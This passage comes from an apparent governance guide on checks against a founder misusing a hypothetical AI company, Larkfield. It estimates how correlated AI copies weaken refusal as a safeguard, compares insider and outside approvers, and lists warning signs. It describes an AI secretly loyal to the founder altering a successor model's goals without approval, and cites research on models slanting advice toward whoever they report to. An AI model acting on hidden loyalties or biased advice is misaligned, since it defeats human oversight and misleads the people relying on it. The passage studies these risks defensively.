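Copies of one model tend to respond alike, as in the earlier example of 20 copies, and recent research gives a rough idea of how little each extra copy adds. This weakens an answer Larkfield might give, that 30 AI agents will do the work of the 30 people and each agent can refuse.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. They measured the correlation between the copies' errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the copies always err together. *N* copies are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent deciders, where ρ is the correlation. Unlike this measure, the effective number of armed forces depends on their sizes. With a correlation of 0.70, ten copies were equivalent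 to about 1.4 independent deciders. Adding copies hardly changed this figure, which stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 for groups of 5 to 40.

By the same formula, 30 copies would count as 30/(1 + 29 × 0.7), or about 1.4 independent deciders. If each decider refused 10 percent of improper orders, the chance that none would refuse a given order would be roughly 0.9^1.4, or 86 percent, compared with 4 percent for 30 independent people. This is a loose estimate, because the experiment tested answers to factual questions rather than refusals, and the formula doesn't directly give the odds of a unanimous decision.

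Claude's constitution says that Claude's decisions about how to respond are more like policies than individual choices. A founder who got one copy to comply would therefore probably get the other copies to comply too.

Using different models helps somewhat. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.40 between models from different families, which would make 30 agents equivalent to about 2.4 independent deciders and lower the chance that none refuses to roughly 78 percent. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, also reduced the correlation, to 0.44.

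These gains may shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among larger models and among models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimization, a common training stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In one model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Developers use such training to make models behave well, so they can't simply leave it out.

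People with similar training can miss the same problems too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked separately from the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Larkfield's two administrators could both overlook the same problem in a request, especially if they learned the job together.

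### Two more insiders or one outsider

After automation, Larkfield considers two ways to protect its training goals. It could add two approvers whom the founder hires, or one whom an outside body chooses and pays, and whom only that body can dismiss. In either case, the software would not start a training run without every approval. Stix and colleagues suggest that AI companies take ideas for such controls from the dual-control systems for nuclear weapons, which no single person can operate.

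The table shows the chance that everyone approves an improper change if the three existing approvers each refuse 10 percent of the time and the outsider refuses 50 percent of the time. In the last column, the founder can replace each existing approver who refuses, but only once, with someone equally likely to refuse.

| Approvers added | No replacements | Founder can replace insiders once |
|---|---|---|
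| None | 73% | 97% |
| Two insiders who each refuse 10% of the time | 59% | 95% |
| Two screened insiders who each refuse 2% of the time | 70% | 97% |
| One protected outsider | 36% | 49% |

The outsider could refuse much less than half the time and still be worth more than the two insiders. If each insider independently refuses 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least one refuses is 19 percent (1 − 0.9²), so the outsider is worth more at any refusal rate above that. If the founder has screened the insiders, the chance of at least one refusal falls to 4 percent, and even a fairly timid outsider would do better. These thresholds are lower still if the insiders' decisions are correlated or the founder can replace them.

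The two insiders could still be the better choice if the founder lets them decide freely and the outsider knows little. An outsider who sees only the founder's summary of each change, or who hopes for a job at Larkfield, might refuse just 5 percent of improper requests. The outsider's post therefore has to pass the same four tests as any other check, including whether the person in it has their own source of information. The outsider also needs a deputy, or a single illness could halt the company's work.

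The founder could fairly object that an outsider will sometimes block lawful changes. If Larkfield retrains its main model ten times a year and the outsider wrongly refuses 5 percent of the requests, Larkfield would lose or delay one lawful change every two years on average. That seems acceptable for protecting the main model's goals, but the same error rate might not be acceptable for an act that staff perform hundreds of times a day.

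Approvers will probably use AI to help them read technical requests, and its advice may depend on whom it reports to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) told eight models that they reported to a company's chief executive, its board or an outside auditor, and asked each whether to cut an investment. In some versions, cutting it would help the chief executive earn a $250,000 bonus. The models had instructions to be objective and none to favour the chief executive.

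So and Imas found that models recommended larger cuts when the company had just missed the bonus target than when it had just passed it. The difference was 8.1 percentage points for models reporting to the chief executive, 3.5 for those reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor. The gap between the chief executive and the auditor could be due to chance, and three of the eight models showed no clear tilt towards the chief executive. Most of the models are also old. The result is a modest reason to let the outside body choose and configure the outsider's AI assistant. It also suggests that independent reporting may not remove the bias completely, since models reporting to the auditor also recommended larger cuts when the company fell short.

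### What the exercise cannot measure

The assessor cannot calculate whether Larkfield's founder would ever give an improper order, or how a particular administrator would respond. Asking staff wouldn't settle it, because they may not know what they would do and may fear the consequences of answering honestly.

The count also covers only the routes the assessor has thought of. If the AI doing Larkfield's engineering were secretly loyal to the founder, it might change the next model's goals without anyone's approval, while the table still showed that three people were necessary. *AI Integrity* (2026), which examines how developers can defend against such loyalties, rates insider threats as "moderately likely". That rating is a judgment about the industry, and an assessor can't turn it into odds for one company.

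The odds also don't reflect how much harm each act would do. After automation, granting unrestricted access and redirecting computing power both require two people, but a week of misdirected computing may do far less harm than a week of access to a model that helps with anything. The assessor has to judge the harm separately before deciding which act to guard against first.

### When to assess the company again

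Because the assessor can't observe the refusal rate, it makes sense to watch for changes in the things that can be observed. Stix and colleagues warn that an AI company could advance very quickly through better software alone, without the new data centres that might alert outsiders. Most of the signs are therefore inside the company. Any of these should prompt a new assessment:

- Fewer people can now perform one of the five acts, even if nobody has left.
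- One person gains permissions that two people used to hold, or keeps emergency access after the emergency is over.
- An AI system starts approving requests, or several approvers start relying on the same model for advice.
- A new internal model is much more capable than the last. *AI Integrity* identifies such jumps as times when executives may face unusual temptation to plant secret loyalties.
- Fewer people can use the strongest model. In the most restrictive case that Stix and colleagues consider, only the chief executive has access and the board has none.
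- Someone who questioned or refused a request leaves, changes jobs or loses access to a system.
- The founder replaces directors, or someone proposes to change the voting rules or the outsider's protections.
- The logs have a gap, or the outside copy arrives late.
- Approvers go for months without questioning anything. There may have been nothing to question, but a drill like the one for the logs can show whether they are still reading what they approve.

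The founder shouldn't decide whether a sign is serious enough to act on. Larkfield's software can send every change in permissions straight to the outside body, which can order a new count without waiting for an employee to report a problem.
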